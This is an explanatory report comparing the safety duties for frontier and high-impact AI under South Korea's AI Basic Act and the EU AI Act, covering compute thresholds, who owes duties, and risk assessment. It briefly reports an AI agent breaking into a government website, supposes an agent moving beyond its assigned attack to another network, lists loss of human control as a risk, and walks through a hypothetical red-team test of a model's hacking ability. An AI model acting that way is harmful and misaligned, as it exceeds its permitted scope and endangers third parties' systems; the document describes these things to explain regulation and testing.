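# Safety duties for high-performance and high-impact AI: what developers must do and report, and what regulators can require

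## The Korean and EU laws and whom they bind

Safety duties for artificial intelligence legally require businesses that build or supply AI to find out what harm their systems could do, reduce it, and account for their efforts to a public authority. South Korea and the European Union each impose such duties through a general statute on AI. Korea's AI Basic Act, which some translators call the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The EU's AI Act is a regulation that has been in force since August 2024, and its duties begin to apply in stages.

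Much of the Korean Act promotes the AI industry through research support, training data, data centres and help for start-ups. The safety duties take up a handful of articles and apply to two categories of AI. High-performance AI means very capable systems, which the rules identify mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. High-impact AI means systems used in listed fields where they can seriously affect life, safety or fundamental rights.

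### Capability or use

A legislator can tie duties to what a model can do or to what somebody uses it for. Capability makes sense as the trigger when the danger is present however the model is used. A model that can help a novice break into a computer network can do so for every customer, whether the developer sells it as a coding assistant or a homework tutor, and the developer is the party that can test it before release and retrain it if the tests go badly. Other harms depend almost entirely on the setting. A small program that ranks job applicants takes little computing power to build and would raise no concern as a classroom exercise, but an employer who relies on it can keep qualified people out of work without noticing.

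The Korean and EU laws both use two triggers, a capability test and a list of uses. A capability test alone would miss the ranking program. If the laws had only a list of uses, no duties would apply to a powerful model until somebody put it to a listed use, and the duty might then fall on a business customer with no way to inspect the model. The pairing of articles below largely follows *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a critical study by a law professor at Seoul National University who also works with the presidential council that wants the Korean Act amended.

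| Trigger | Korea: AI Basic Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High-performance AI: safety duties (Art. 32) | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk: duties for all general-purpose models (Art. 53) and further ones for this group (Art. 55) |
| Use | High-impact AI: checking whether a system belongs to the category (Art. 33) | High-risk AI systems: classification (Art. 6) |
| Use | High-impact AI: risk plans, explanations, human oversight, records (Art. 34) | High-risk AI systems: duties of the supplier (Art. 16) and of the business that uses the system (Art. 26) |
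| Use | High-impact AI: impact assessment (Art. 35) | High-risk AI systems: impact assessment (Art. 27) |

The Korean and EU categories match only roughly. Article 32 covers any kind of AI system that meets its criteria, while the corresponding EU duties apply to general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The Korean definition of high-impact AI, as translated by the Washington research centre CSET in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten fields, from energy supply and drinking water to the assessment of pupils, and lets the government add more by decree. The list includes hiring and loan assessments. The EU's high-risk list also includes employment, and its high-risk category separately covers AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The EU Act also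 bans some practices outright, which the Korean Act does not.

### Where the Korean Act came from

The ministry had wanted a law of this kind for years. Members of the National Assembly introduced eleven bills in its previous term, and a subcommittee merged them in February 2023. The merged bill included a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed at the end of the term. Members of the next Assembly introduced nineteen bills. The committee for science and ICT combined them into one on 26 November 2024, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December, during the political crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law.

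During the consolidation, the drafters changed "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI", a term partly drawn from Canada's proposed AI and Data Act. That bill lapsed eleven days after the Korean vote, when Canada's parliament was prorogued. The substance of the Korean law drew more on the EU Act. Park describes the statute as the EU Act with reduced stringency, and attributes the choice of model partly to the ministry's wish to act quickly and gain authority over a new field. He had advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021, so he describes its motives as a participant, but the parallels between the two texts do not depend on his account.

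Park traces Article 32 in part to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also links the article to the declarations that governments signed at the AI summits in Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The Korean Act therefore combines EU-style rules on uses of AI with rules on models that draw partly on the California bill.

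### Which Korean rules bind

The Korean statute is short and leaves much to lower-level rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the September 2025 drafts, gives the hierarchy as the Act, then the Enforcement Decree, then ministry notices, then guidelines. The government issued the final Decree the day before the Act took effect, and the ministry released most of its final guidelines the next day.

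Article 32 of the Act requires an operator of high-performance AI to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the minister. The Decree, rather than the Act, sets the compute figure. A ministry notice specifies the methods for carrying out the duties and the details of the submission, and a guideline offers worked methods, examples and forms.

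The Act and the Decree are binding, but whether a notice is binding depends on the article that authorizes it. Article 32(3) requires the minister to determine and publish the "specific implementation methods" for high-performance AI, and nothing in it suggests that compliance is optional. Under Article 34(2), the minister also publishes details for high-impact AI, but only "may recommend" that operators comply with them. On that wording, a supplier of high-impact AI that departs from the notice can still argue that it met Article 34(1) and the Decree by other means, while a developer of high-performance AI that ignores the notice on safety has a much weaker argument.

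The guidelines do not bind businesses or courts. They still matter because the ministry will presumably apply its own reading until a court rejects it, and because they give the only official answers to some basic questions. Those answers can also change quickly. In September 2026, the newspaper 서울신문 (2026) reported in *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* that the ministry was rewriting its two guidelines on high-impact AI, one on which systems qualify and the other on what operators must do. The ministry's internal target was January 2027, with publication by mid-2027 at the latest.

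### One hiring tool, four parties

One of those basic questions is who owes the duties. Park works through it using the example of a tool that assesses job applicants. One company makes the tool, a start-up resells it unaltered, and a hiring company buys it from the start-up and uses it to assess an applicant.

The EU Act gives each of them a separate role. The maker is the *provider*, the business that places the system on the market, and has most of the high-risk duties. The reseller is a *distributor* and has lighter duties. It must check that the tool carries the CE mark (the maker's declaration that it conforms to EU rules), must not pass on a tool that breaks the rules, and must cooperate with the authorities. The hiring company is the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work and is responsible for human oversight and monitoring there. The applicant is the *affected person*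 whom these duties are meant to protect.

The Korean Act regulates one class, the "AI business operator", which has two kinds. In the English version on the website of NYCU, a university in Taiwan, a *developer* "develops and provides AI", while the second kind of operator uses AI provided by a developer to offer AI products or services. That version calls the second kind a "deployer", but *AI-using operator* is less easily confused with the EU role. A *user* receives the product or service. An *affected person* is someone whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights are significantly affected by the product or service.

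| Party | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the tool | Provider: main high-risk duties | Developer and AI-using operator: high-impact duties |
| Reseller | Distributor: checking and cooperation | AI-using operator: high-impact duties |
| Hiring company | Deployer: oversight and monitoring in use | User: no operator duties |
| Applicant | Affected person | Affected person |

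The two laws differ most on companies that use AI in hiring. The Korean ministry's guideline on high-impact AI excludes businesses that use AI internally from the Act, on the grounds that they do not "provide" an AI product or service to anyone. The ministry was worried about burdening every industry that uses AI. Many had assumed that "AI-using operator" was the Korean term for what the EU calls a deployer. Park argues that the phrase "by use of" makes little sense if it describes makers and resellers, that the drafters were copying a law that does bind deployers, and that courts need not follow the guideline. He also objects that, under the ministry's reading, the Act protects the employer rather than the applicant.

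Neither reading fits the text well. An employer that screens its own candidates does not, in ordinary language, provide an AI service, so the ministry's reading is stronger on that point. But the definition also refers to AI that a developer has provided, and it is hard to see how the maker of the tool can be an AI-using operator of its own product. Until a Korean court decides, an employer that relies on the guideline has the regulator's support but no guarantee that a court will agree. In November 2026, 김 (2026) reported in the ZDNet Korea article *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* the complaint that it was still unclear who owed which duties.

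The Korean result looks harsh for the reseller, because it shares high-impact duties with the maker while its larger customer owes none. The draft Decree softened this. According to Baker Botts, a business further down the chain could count as having met a duty if the developer had already fulfilled it and the business had not substantially changed the system's functions.

Suppose the maker built its tool on another company's general-purpose model. In the EU, the model's provider has duties under Article 53, and also under Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. The maker remains the provider of the hiring tool. If someone later modifies the tool substantially or changes its purpose, Article 25 determines who becomes responsible. In Korea, Article 32 applies to the model's developer if the model is capable enough. But Park finds no Korean rule on how duties move after a modification,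 and no clear statement that the developer of a general-purpose model is free of high-impact duties when a customer turns the model into a hiring tool.

The EU Act covers foreign businesses that place AI on the EU market, and the Korean Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. A foreign operator without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any of four conditions. The US International Trade Administration lists them in *South Korea AI Basic Act*: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year, or a past fine for disobeying a ministry order. Korean public bodies can also be operators. The Korean Act does not cover defence or national security, and 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*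 that the presidential AI council resolved on 6 November 2026 to seek a separate law for them.

### When the duties apply

In Korea, the duties for both categories took effect on 22 January 2026. But the ministry is holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as loss of life.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models came first, applying from 2 August 2025 according to the timeline of FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The duties for high-risk systems were to follow a year later, when the AI Act became generally applicable, but the EU postponed them days before they were due. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Park connects the European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus with the 2024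 Draghi report, which blamed burdensome digital rules for Europe's weak competitiveness, and with American criticism at the 2025 Paris AI summit.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now take effect on two dates. The law firm Garrigues explains in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields listed in Annex III, such as employment. They apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The postponement of these dates did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) shows the Act's general date of application unchanged.

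If the hiring tool counts as high-impact, its maker has owed duties under Korean law since January 2026 and will owe the corresponding EU duties almost two years after that date. A developer of a very capable general-purpose model became subject to EU duties first and Korean duties about six months later.

### The claim to be first

The EU enacted duties for the most capable models before the Korean Assembly voted, and they had applied for more than five months when Article 32 of the Korean Act took effect in January 2026. The Korea Herald reported that month that Korean officials called their own safety duties for frontier systems a world-first legislative step, although the deputy minister in charge, Kim Kyeong-man, added that this was "not about boasting". The newspaper contrasted Korea's technical thresholds with an EU approach that targets applications such as recruitment and health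 care, a comparison that omits the EU's duties under Articles 53 and 55.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the successor to SB 1047, also preceded the Korean law, taking effect three weeks earlier, on 1 January 2026. Korea legislated before California, however, which adopted its act in September 2025. Although neither California nor the EU is a country, an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so developers already owed frontier safety duties under the law of 27 countries when Article 32 took effect.

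Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* correctly counts Korea as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to enact a comprehensive AI law. But Park calls the Korean Act the first law of its kind in full effect, and the EU's postponement has lengthened Korea's lead in application. Korean duties for capable models and for sensitive uses are both in force, while the EU's high-risk duties are still more than a year away. The lead is smaller in practice, because in January 2026 the ministry believed that no existing model met the criteria of Article 32 and that no service in Korea yet counted as high-impact.

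## Deciding whether a model is capable enough to be covered

In January 2026, the Korean ministry concluded that no existing model met the three criteria of Article 32, which are how much computing went into a model, how advanced its technology is, and how much harm it could do. The EU test also starts from computing, but its threshold is a tenth of Korea's, and crossing it has a different consequence. A developer can therefore owe full safety duties for a model in the EU and none for the same model in Korea.

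### Korea's three conditions

Article 32 mentions only training compute, and Article 24(1) of the Enforcement Decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). As Park explains, the Decree also adds two qualitative conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Article 32's duties do not apply to a system that fails any of the three conditions.

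Short summaries often leave out the qualitative conditions. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley, gives only the compute figure. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists all three conditions in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), but a page later treats any AI above the compute threshold as covered.

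The compute condition at least sets a numerical threshold. "State-of-the-art" is relative, so a model could meet that condition at release and fail it a year later because competitors have overtaken it, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The harm condition is partly circular, because a developer has to identify and assess risks, which is the first duty in Article 32, before it can tell whether the law applies. A developer that tests little will also find it easier to conclude that its model poses no broad risk.

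It is also unclear whether the test applies to a model or to each product built on it. Article 32 refers to an AI "system", and BSA wants the ministry to confirm that this means the underlying model. Hundreds of translation apps and chatbots can use the same language model, and on a literal reading each of them is a system trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. BSA's reading fits a compute threshold better, since the compute is used to train the model.

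### The EU's presumption

The test in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks providers to estimate the total compute before a large training run begins, so it may be notified months before there is a finished model to examine.

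When notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it.

The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the results of capability tests, which can cover the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also include the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The provider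 of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

| | Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁶ FLOP or more | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Effect of crossing it | Duties apply if the two other conditions also hold | The law presumes that the duties apply |
| Below the line | No duties under Article 32 | The Commission can still designate the model |
| Telling the regulator | No separate notice of crossing the line | Notification within two weeks |
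| Way out for a model above the line | Show that another condition fails | Rebut the presumption |

The difference in how the two laws use compute matters more than the tenfold difference between their thresholds. Korea's law covers a model only if it was trained with enough compute, whatever the model can do. In the EU, compute is one way to establish that a model is capable enough to be covered, and the Commission can also use other criteria. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The Commission could designate it under Annex XIII, but the Korean ministry could not cover it under Article 32.

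### A total, not a speed

The threshold figures are often misread. Cooley correctly describes the Korean threshold as a cumulative number of operations, but Eichen (2026), an otherwise detailed guide to the law, gives it as 10²⁶ floating-point operations *per second*. The two are easy to confuse because engineers use "FLOPS" for a computer's speed, while "FLOPs" in legal summaries means "floating-point operations".

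A data centre might have 50,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40 per cent of their peak, the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reaches the Korean threshold of 10²⁶ total operations in five million seconds, or about 58 days. If the threshold were misread as 10²⁶ operations per second, a developer would need five million such clusters before Article 32 applied.

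That calculation is also a way of measuring compute. According to Baker Botts, the ministry's draft safety guideline of September 2025 described three methods: theoretical estimation, statistical estimation and hardware logs. The Commission's guidelines similarly let providers estimate compute from the hardware they used or the model's design. Near a threshold, a small error can change whether a model exceeds it. If the cluster trains for 56 days, the total is 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak and just over 10²⁶ at 42 per cent.

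The usual theoretical estimate needs only two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. To make a prediction for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula includes only the *active* parameters.

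Take a model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly ten times the EU line and 4 per cent short of Korea's.

### Training after the main run

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and train it further on problems where they can check the answer. Under the draft notice that BSA commented on in August 2026, "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning" counts towards the Korean total. But a developer may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to improving the model's capabilities.

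Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has it write 3 trillion tokens of practice answers in mathematics and programming, keeps the best trillion, and trains on those. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six.

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on 40 trillion tokens | 9.60 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens of practice answers | 0.24 × 10²⁵ |
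| Training on the best 1 trillion | 0.24 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 10.08 × 10²⁵ |
| Total without the cost of writing the 2 trillion discarded tokens | 9.92 × 10²⁵ |

The full total exceeds the Korean threshold by less than 1 per cent, so the model would fall below it if the developer could exclude the discarded answers. The developer could argue that the model learned nothing from those answers. The ministry could reply that the developer found the good answers by generating and rejecting bad ones. BSA complains that the draft leaves "substantial contribution" undefined, and in a case like this, whether Article 32 applies would depend on that definition.

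The EU also counts computation used after pre-training. A recital of the AI Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as activities to include. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent. That tolerance makes no difference in the EU for the model in the example, because its total is far above the threshold. In Korea, the same tolerance would leave it unclear whether the model reaches the threshold, because an estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶.

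### When a company that modifies a model becomes responsible

Customers also modify models, and any training they do adds to the model's total training compute. Under the draft notice, a business takes on all the Article 32 duties if it substantially modifies an AI and the AI meets the three conditions as a result. This would partly fill the gap that Park found in the Korean rules on modification, but only for high-performance AI.

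Suppose the developer skips the practice answers and sells its model at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer then trains it further with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶. If that counts as a substantial modification and the other conditions hold, the customer must meet every duty in Article 32, while the original developer has no duties under it because its model was below the threshold. BSA objects that the customer would have to assess risks from a training process it never saw, without access to the original data or test results.

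The objection is fair, but BSA's proposal to limit the customer's duties to risks arising from the modification would leave a gap. The original developer would still be below the threshold, so nobody would have to assess the roughly 95 per cent of the training done before the modification. Requiring the developer to hand over its test results would deal with the problem more directly.

The EU would treat the same two companies differently. The developer already has duties because its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, here 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer used far less. But if the customer does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the customer exceeds.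 Whether the customer becomes a provider may therefore depend on whether the developer discloses its compute.

A one-third threshold also appears in accounts of the Korean guidelines, but as a share of parameters. Eichen lists modifications that can shift responsibility to a downstream company, and the first is "retaining a significant portion (≥ 1/3) of parameters". "Retaining" is almost certainly a mistake for "retraining". Taken literally, the rule could shift responsibility to a company that made only light adjustments, since almost all of these keep nearly all of a model's parameters, while a company that rebuilt most of the model could escape responsibility by keeping less than a third.

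Even with that correction, a share of parameters is an odd measure. A company that fine-tunes all 400 billion parameters on a billion tokens retrains the entire model but uses only 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one forty-thousandth of the original compute. Another common technique, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, can change a model's behaviour just as much. A strict one-third rule would cover the company that fine-tunes every parameter but not one that uses this technique.

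Eichen's list also includes fine-tuning that changes a system's scope or risk profile, changes to its architecture, integration with high-impact AI, and deployment in a new environment that expands its use. The last two need no further training, but they make sense if the modification affects the harm condition. For example, a developer might plausibly conclude that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP poses no broad risk as a writing assistant, but a customer might then connect it to the controls of a power grid. However, this list comes from guidelines, and according to BSA the draft notice does not specify what makes a modification substantial, so companies fine-tuning large models still had no binding definition seven months after Article 32 took effect.

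### Whether any model is covered

Two newspapers reported the government's January 2026 statement differently. The Korea Herald reported that the government believed no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul daily, gave the compute figure and then reported the government as saying that no model in the world reached this standard, which could mean the compute threshold alone. Outsiders can check, at least roughly, whether any model reaches that threshold, but deciding whether a model meets all the criteria is partly a judgement about technology and harm.

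On compute alone, the government's claim was probably wrong. Park cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in 2025. Park calls such forecasts speculative, and the developers have not published totals that would settle the question. But the government would be right only if the Grok 4 estimate were more than five times the true figure and the GPT-4.5 estimate almost four times. Those errors would be far larger than the few per cent involved in the disputes over discarded practice answers and chip utilisation.

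The claim about all three conditions is only slightly easier to defend. By January 2026, GPT-4.5 was almost a year old and OpenAI had released newer models, so one could argue that it was no longer state of the art. That argument doesn't apply to every model, because some models are always the most advanced. For those, the ministry would have to argue either that the developers had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP or that the models posed no broad risk to life, safety or rights.

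Events since then have weakened the argument about risk. ZDNet Korea reported on 14 November that Australia's government said OpenAI had told it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. Such a break-in need not endanger lives, but the same skill used against a hospital or an electricity network could. The article restates Korea's three conditions but names no covered model, and the ministry does not appear to have named one since January.

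Nothing in the Korean system forces a decision on whether a model is covered. Article 32 does not require a developer to report a model that exceeds the compute threshold but, in the developer's view, fails another condition. The ministry is also unlikely to ask, given its grace period on investigations. It may have a diplomatic reason for caution too. Park writes that no Korean model reaches the threshold and that only a few American ones might, so a finding of coverage would initially burden only American companies. He also says that the government has weighed those companies' views carefully because of the alliance with Washington and possible trade disputes. That would explain some reluctance, though it is not evidence that the January statement was insincere.

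The statement gives developers limited protection. It was a remark to reporters expressing a belief about the models of that time, and the companies know far more about their own compute than the ministry does. A developer whose records show 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be unwise to rely on the statement.

### Compute as a measure of danger

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that training compute does not reliably predict risk and that the National Assembly should remove it from Article 32. ITIF recommends that Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after deployment, monitor failures and publish the findings.

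ITIF wrote its criticism before the government finalised the Decree. The conditions on technology and harm address part of that criticism, since a very large but harmless model can now fall outside Article 32. Dangerous models below the threshold are still not covered, because a model must meet all three conditions.

A developer can improve a model's performance without further training by letting it reason at greater length before answering, giving it software tools, or running it many times and keeping the best result. Suppose a model breaks into a particular system in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. None of this computing counts as training compute, because it happens when the model runs.

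Better methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a smaller share of dangerous models over time, unless the government lowers it. But cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold, which creates pressure to raise it.

Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party and eleven other members introduced a bill on 25 June 2026 that directly addresses one run-time risk. According to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, it would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

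The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. A developer must plan how much computing to buy or rent before it trains a model, so it can know in advance that safety duties are likely to apply. Capability is much harder to forecast, and measuring it takes time and expertise. A company's tests could also miss some of a model's abilities, by accident or on purpose, whereas a false compute figure is difficult to reconcile with chip records and electricity bills. Training at 10²⁶ FLOP costs too much for start-ups and university laboratories, so a threshold at that level leaves them outside the rules without a separate exemption. Under some US state laws, coverage also depends on the developer's size.

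Testing after deployment, as ITIF proposes, would reveal problems that measuring compute cannot, but only after the public had been exposed to them. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed something closer to a capability trigger. Newsis, a Korean news agency, described it in September 2026 as a system of checkpoints, with outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reaches a certain level of ability. Even that system needs some way to choose which models to evaluate, and compute is a reasonable first filter. The Korean test's weakness is that it has no second filter for models that compute misses.

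The government could change the 10²⁶ figure by amending the Decree, without a vote in the Assembly, just as the Commission can change the EU figure by delegated act. Changing the measure used in Article 32 would require amending the Act. The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to review the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether a cumulative compute threshold is still appropriate, and wants the ministry to hold back the notice until the review ends.

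### The bill to let the state designate models

On 3 August 2026, Kim Seong-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine other members of the Assembly introduced a bill that would supply the missing filter. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. 안 reports that the sponsors see new threats from high-performance models and consider the present law inadequate on safety management and cyberattacks. They say the Act contains only general provisions on high-impact AI. This overlooks Article 32, but if the ministry is right that Article 32 covers no model, their complaint is justified in practice.

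The Korean bill's power would resemble the Commission's but have a narrower purpose. Annex XIII covers capability and reach, and the EU's idea of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The Korean bill concentrates on security and public safety, and its stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure and the public. The state could act on a model because of its capabilities, but only if officials learned of the danger. To do so, they would need access to the model or credible test results, and the developer usually controls both.

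By 7 August, it was one of nine bills to amend the Act that members had introduced since 22 June. Two were open for public comment, and the other seven had gone to the Assembly's science and ICT committee.

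## Assessing and reducing the risks of a covered model

Article 32 of the Korean Act and Article 55 of the EU AI Act both require the developer of a covered model to assess and reduce the model's risks, but neither sets a maximum level of risk. The developer mostly decides how much risk is acceptable, and the two systems differ mainly in how closely they direct that decision.

This section uses one hypothetical model to illustrate both procedures. Its developer trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it meets Korea's two other conditions. Before release, the developer's security team has the model attack 50 simulated corporate networks once each. It gains full control of nine, while the developer's previous model gained full control of one. The developer wants to sell access to the new model in Korea and the EU within two months.

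### Which steps are binding

Article 32(1) does not mention testing, independent assessors or how often to repeat the work. The Act leaves those details to the ministry's notice, which was still a draft when BSA (2026) commented on it on 24 August. The detailed steps therefore come from the AI Safety Assurance Guideline of 22 January 2026. The ministry may revise the guideline as technology and risks change, according to Digital Policy Alert's online register entry, *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*.

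Eichen summarises the steps and writes "must" throughout, but those that come only from the guideline are recommendations.

| Step in Korea | Source | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life | Article 32(1) | Yes |
| Draw on research, past incidents and red-team tests | Guideline | No |
| Analyse severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability | Guideline | No |
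| Document the assessment and update it every quarter | Guideline | No |
| Use assessors independent of development, business and marketing | Guideline | No |
| Apply stricter approval requirements to higher risks | Guideline | No |
| Repeat the assessment after mitigation | Guideline | No |

The recommended steps still carry some legal weight. A developer that skipped all of them would find it hard to prove that it had assessed anything, and the final notice could make some of them compulsory. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a newsletter from the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), summarises the notice's first draft and calls the obligations "minimum duties", which suggests that the ministry meant to set a minimum standard rather than require the best available practice.

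Article 55 of the EU Act is more specific. The provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Article 32 has no separate cybersecurity duty, though the Korean guideline includes security vulnerabilities among the risks to look for.

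The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Independent experts drafted the Code, the Commission published it in July 2025, and signing is voluntary. A signatory first writes a safety framework for assessing severe risks and responding as they rise. It then applies the framework to each covered model and records the results in a Model Report for the AI Office.

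### Finding the risks

Under the Korean guideline, the developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and ways to misuse the model. The company in the example already has its most important evidence, the test on the 50 networks. It would add research on AI-assisted hacking and records of past attacks. For red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, it could also consult a guide that the ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published on 7 July 2026. The guide defines the targets of such tests across four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency*.

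The company then has to work out whom a hacking model could hurt, and how. The draft notice that BSA discusses defines risk by how likely an infringement of someone's life, body or fundamental rights is, and how severe the harm could be. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers clearly fits this definition. Theft of customer records or money probably does too, because Korea's Constitution protects privacy and property, as BSA points out in objecting to the definition's breadth. The injured person need not be a customer of the developer, which matters for hacking because the victims usually have no relationship with the company whose model the attacker used.

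According to BKL, the first draft limited risk to "technically foreseeable" cases. The wording BSA quotes a year later has no such limit, although Digital Policy Alert describes the January guideline as covering reasonably foreseeable risks. After a result of nine networks out of 50, the company could not plausibly call hacking unforeseeable. But it might use a foreseeability limit to leave out behavior it had never tested, such as an agent finishing its assigned attack and moving on to another company's network.

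A signatory of the EU Code has less choice. Every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people

Cyber offence includes enabling people with little skill to carry out large attacks and increasing the damage that skilled attackers can do. The signatory must also search, with more discretion, for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It then develops scenarios for each risk it identifies. For the hypothetical model, one scenario might involve an unskilled criminal group attacking dozens of hospitals. Another might involve experienced hackers using the model to break into an electricity company's systems in days instead of months.

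A Korean developer could use this list to fill out the guideline's general categories. *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues at Korea's AI Safety Institute, translates and explains the Code for Korean readers. It is reference material and does not state an official position. However, BKL reports that the ministry referred to EU and US standards in its own draft guideline, to help companies follow similar procedures in different countries.

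### Measuring what the model can do

Since attackers can retry, a test with one attempt per network understates the danger. The Code requires signatories to draw out as much of a model's capability in testing as realistic attackers could, including by giving it suitable tools and enough computing power. The company therefore repeats the test with ten attempts at each network and counts a network as compromised if any attempt succeeds. It later repeats the ten-attempt test with safeguards on.

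| Test | Networks lost, out of 50 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 9 | 18% | 10–31% |
| Ten attempts each | 16 | 32% | 21–46% |
| Ten attempts each, with safeguards | 3 | 6% | 2–16% |

The intervals are wide because 50 networks is a small sample. A different set of 50 could easily have given a result several percentage points higher or lower.

These figures measure what the model can do, and the company still has to estimate the harm. The Code calls for risk modelling, which traces how a capability could lead to damage. Here, that means considering how many groups would try to use the model for attacks, how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones, and how often defenders would notice an intrusion in time. If nobody was defending the simulated networks, the model might do much worse against a bank with a security team on duty. The signatory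 then estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. It has considerable freedom in making these estimates, and two competent teams could reach quite different ones from the same test.

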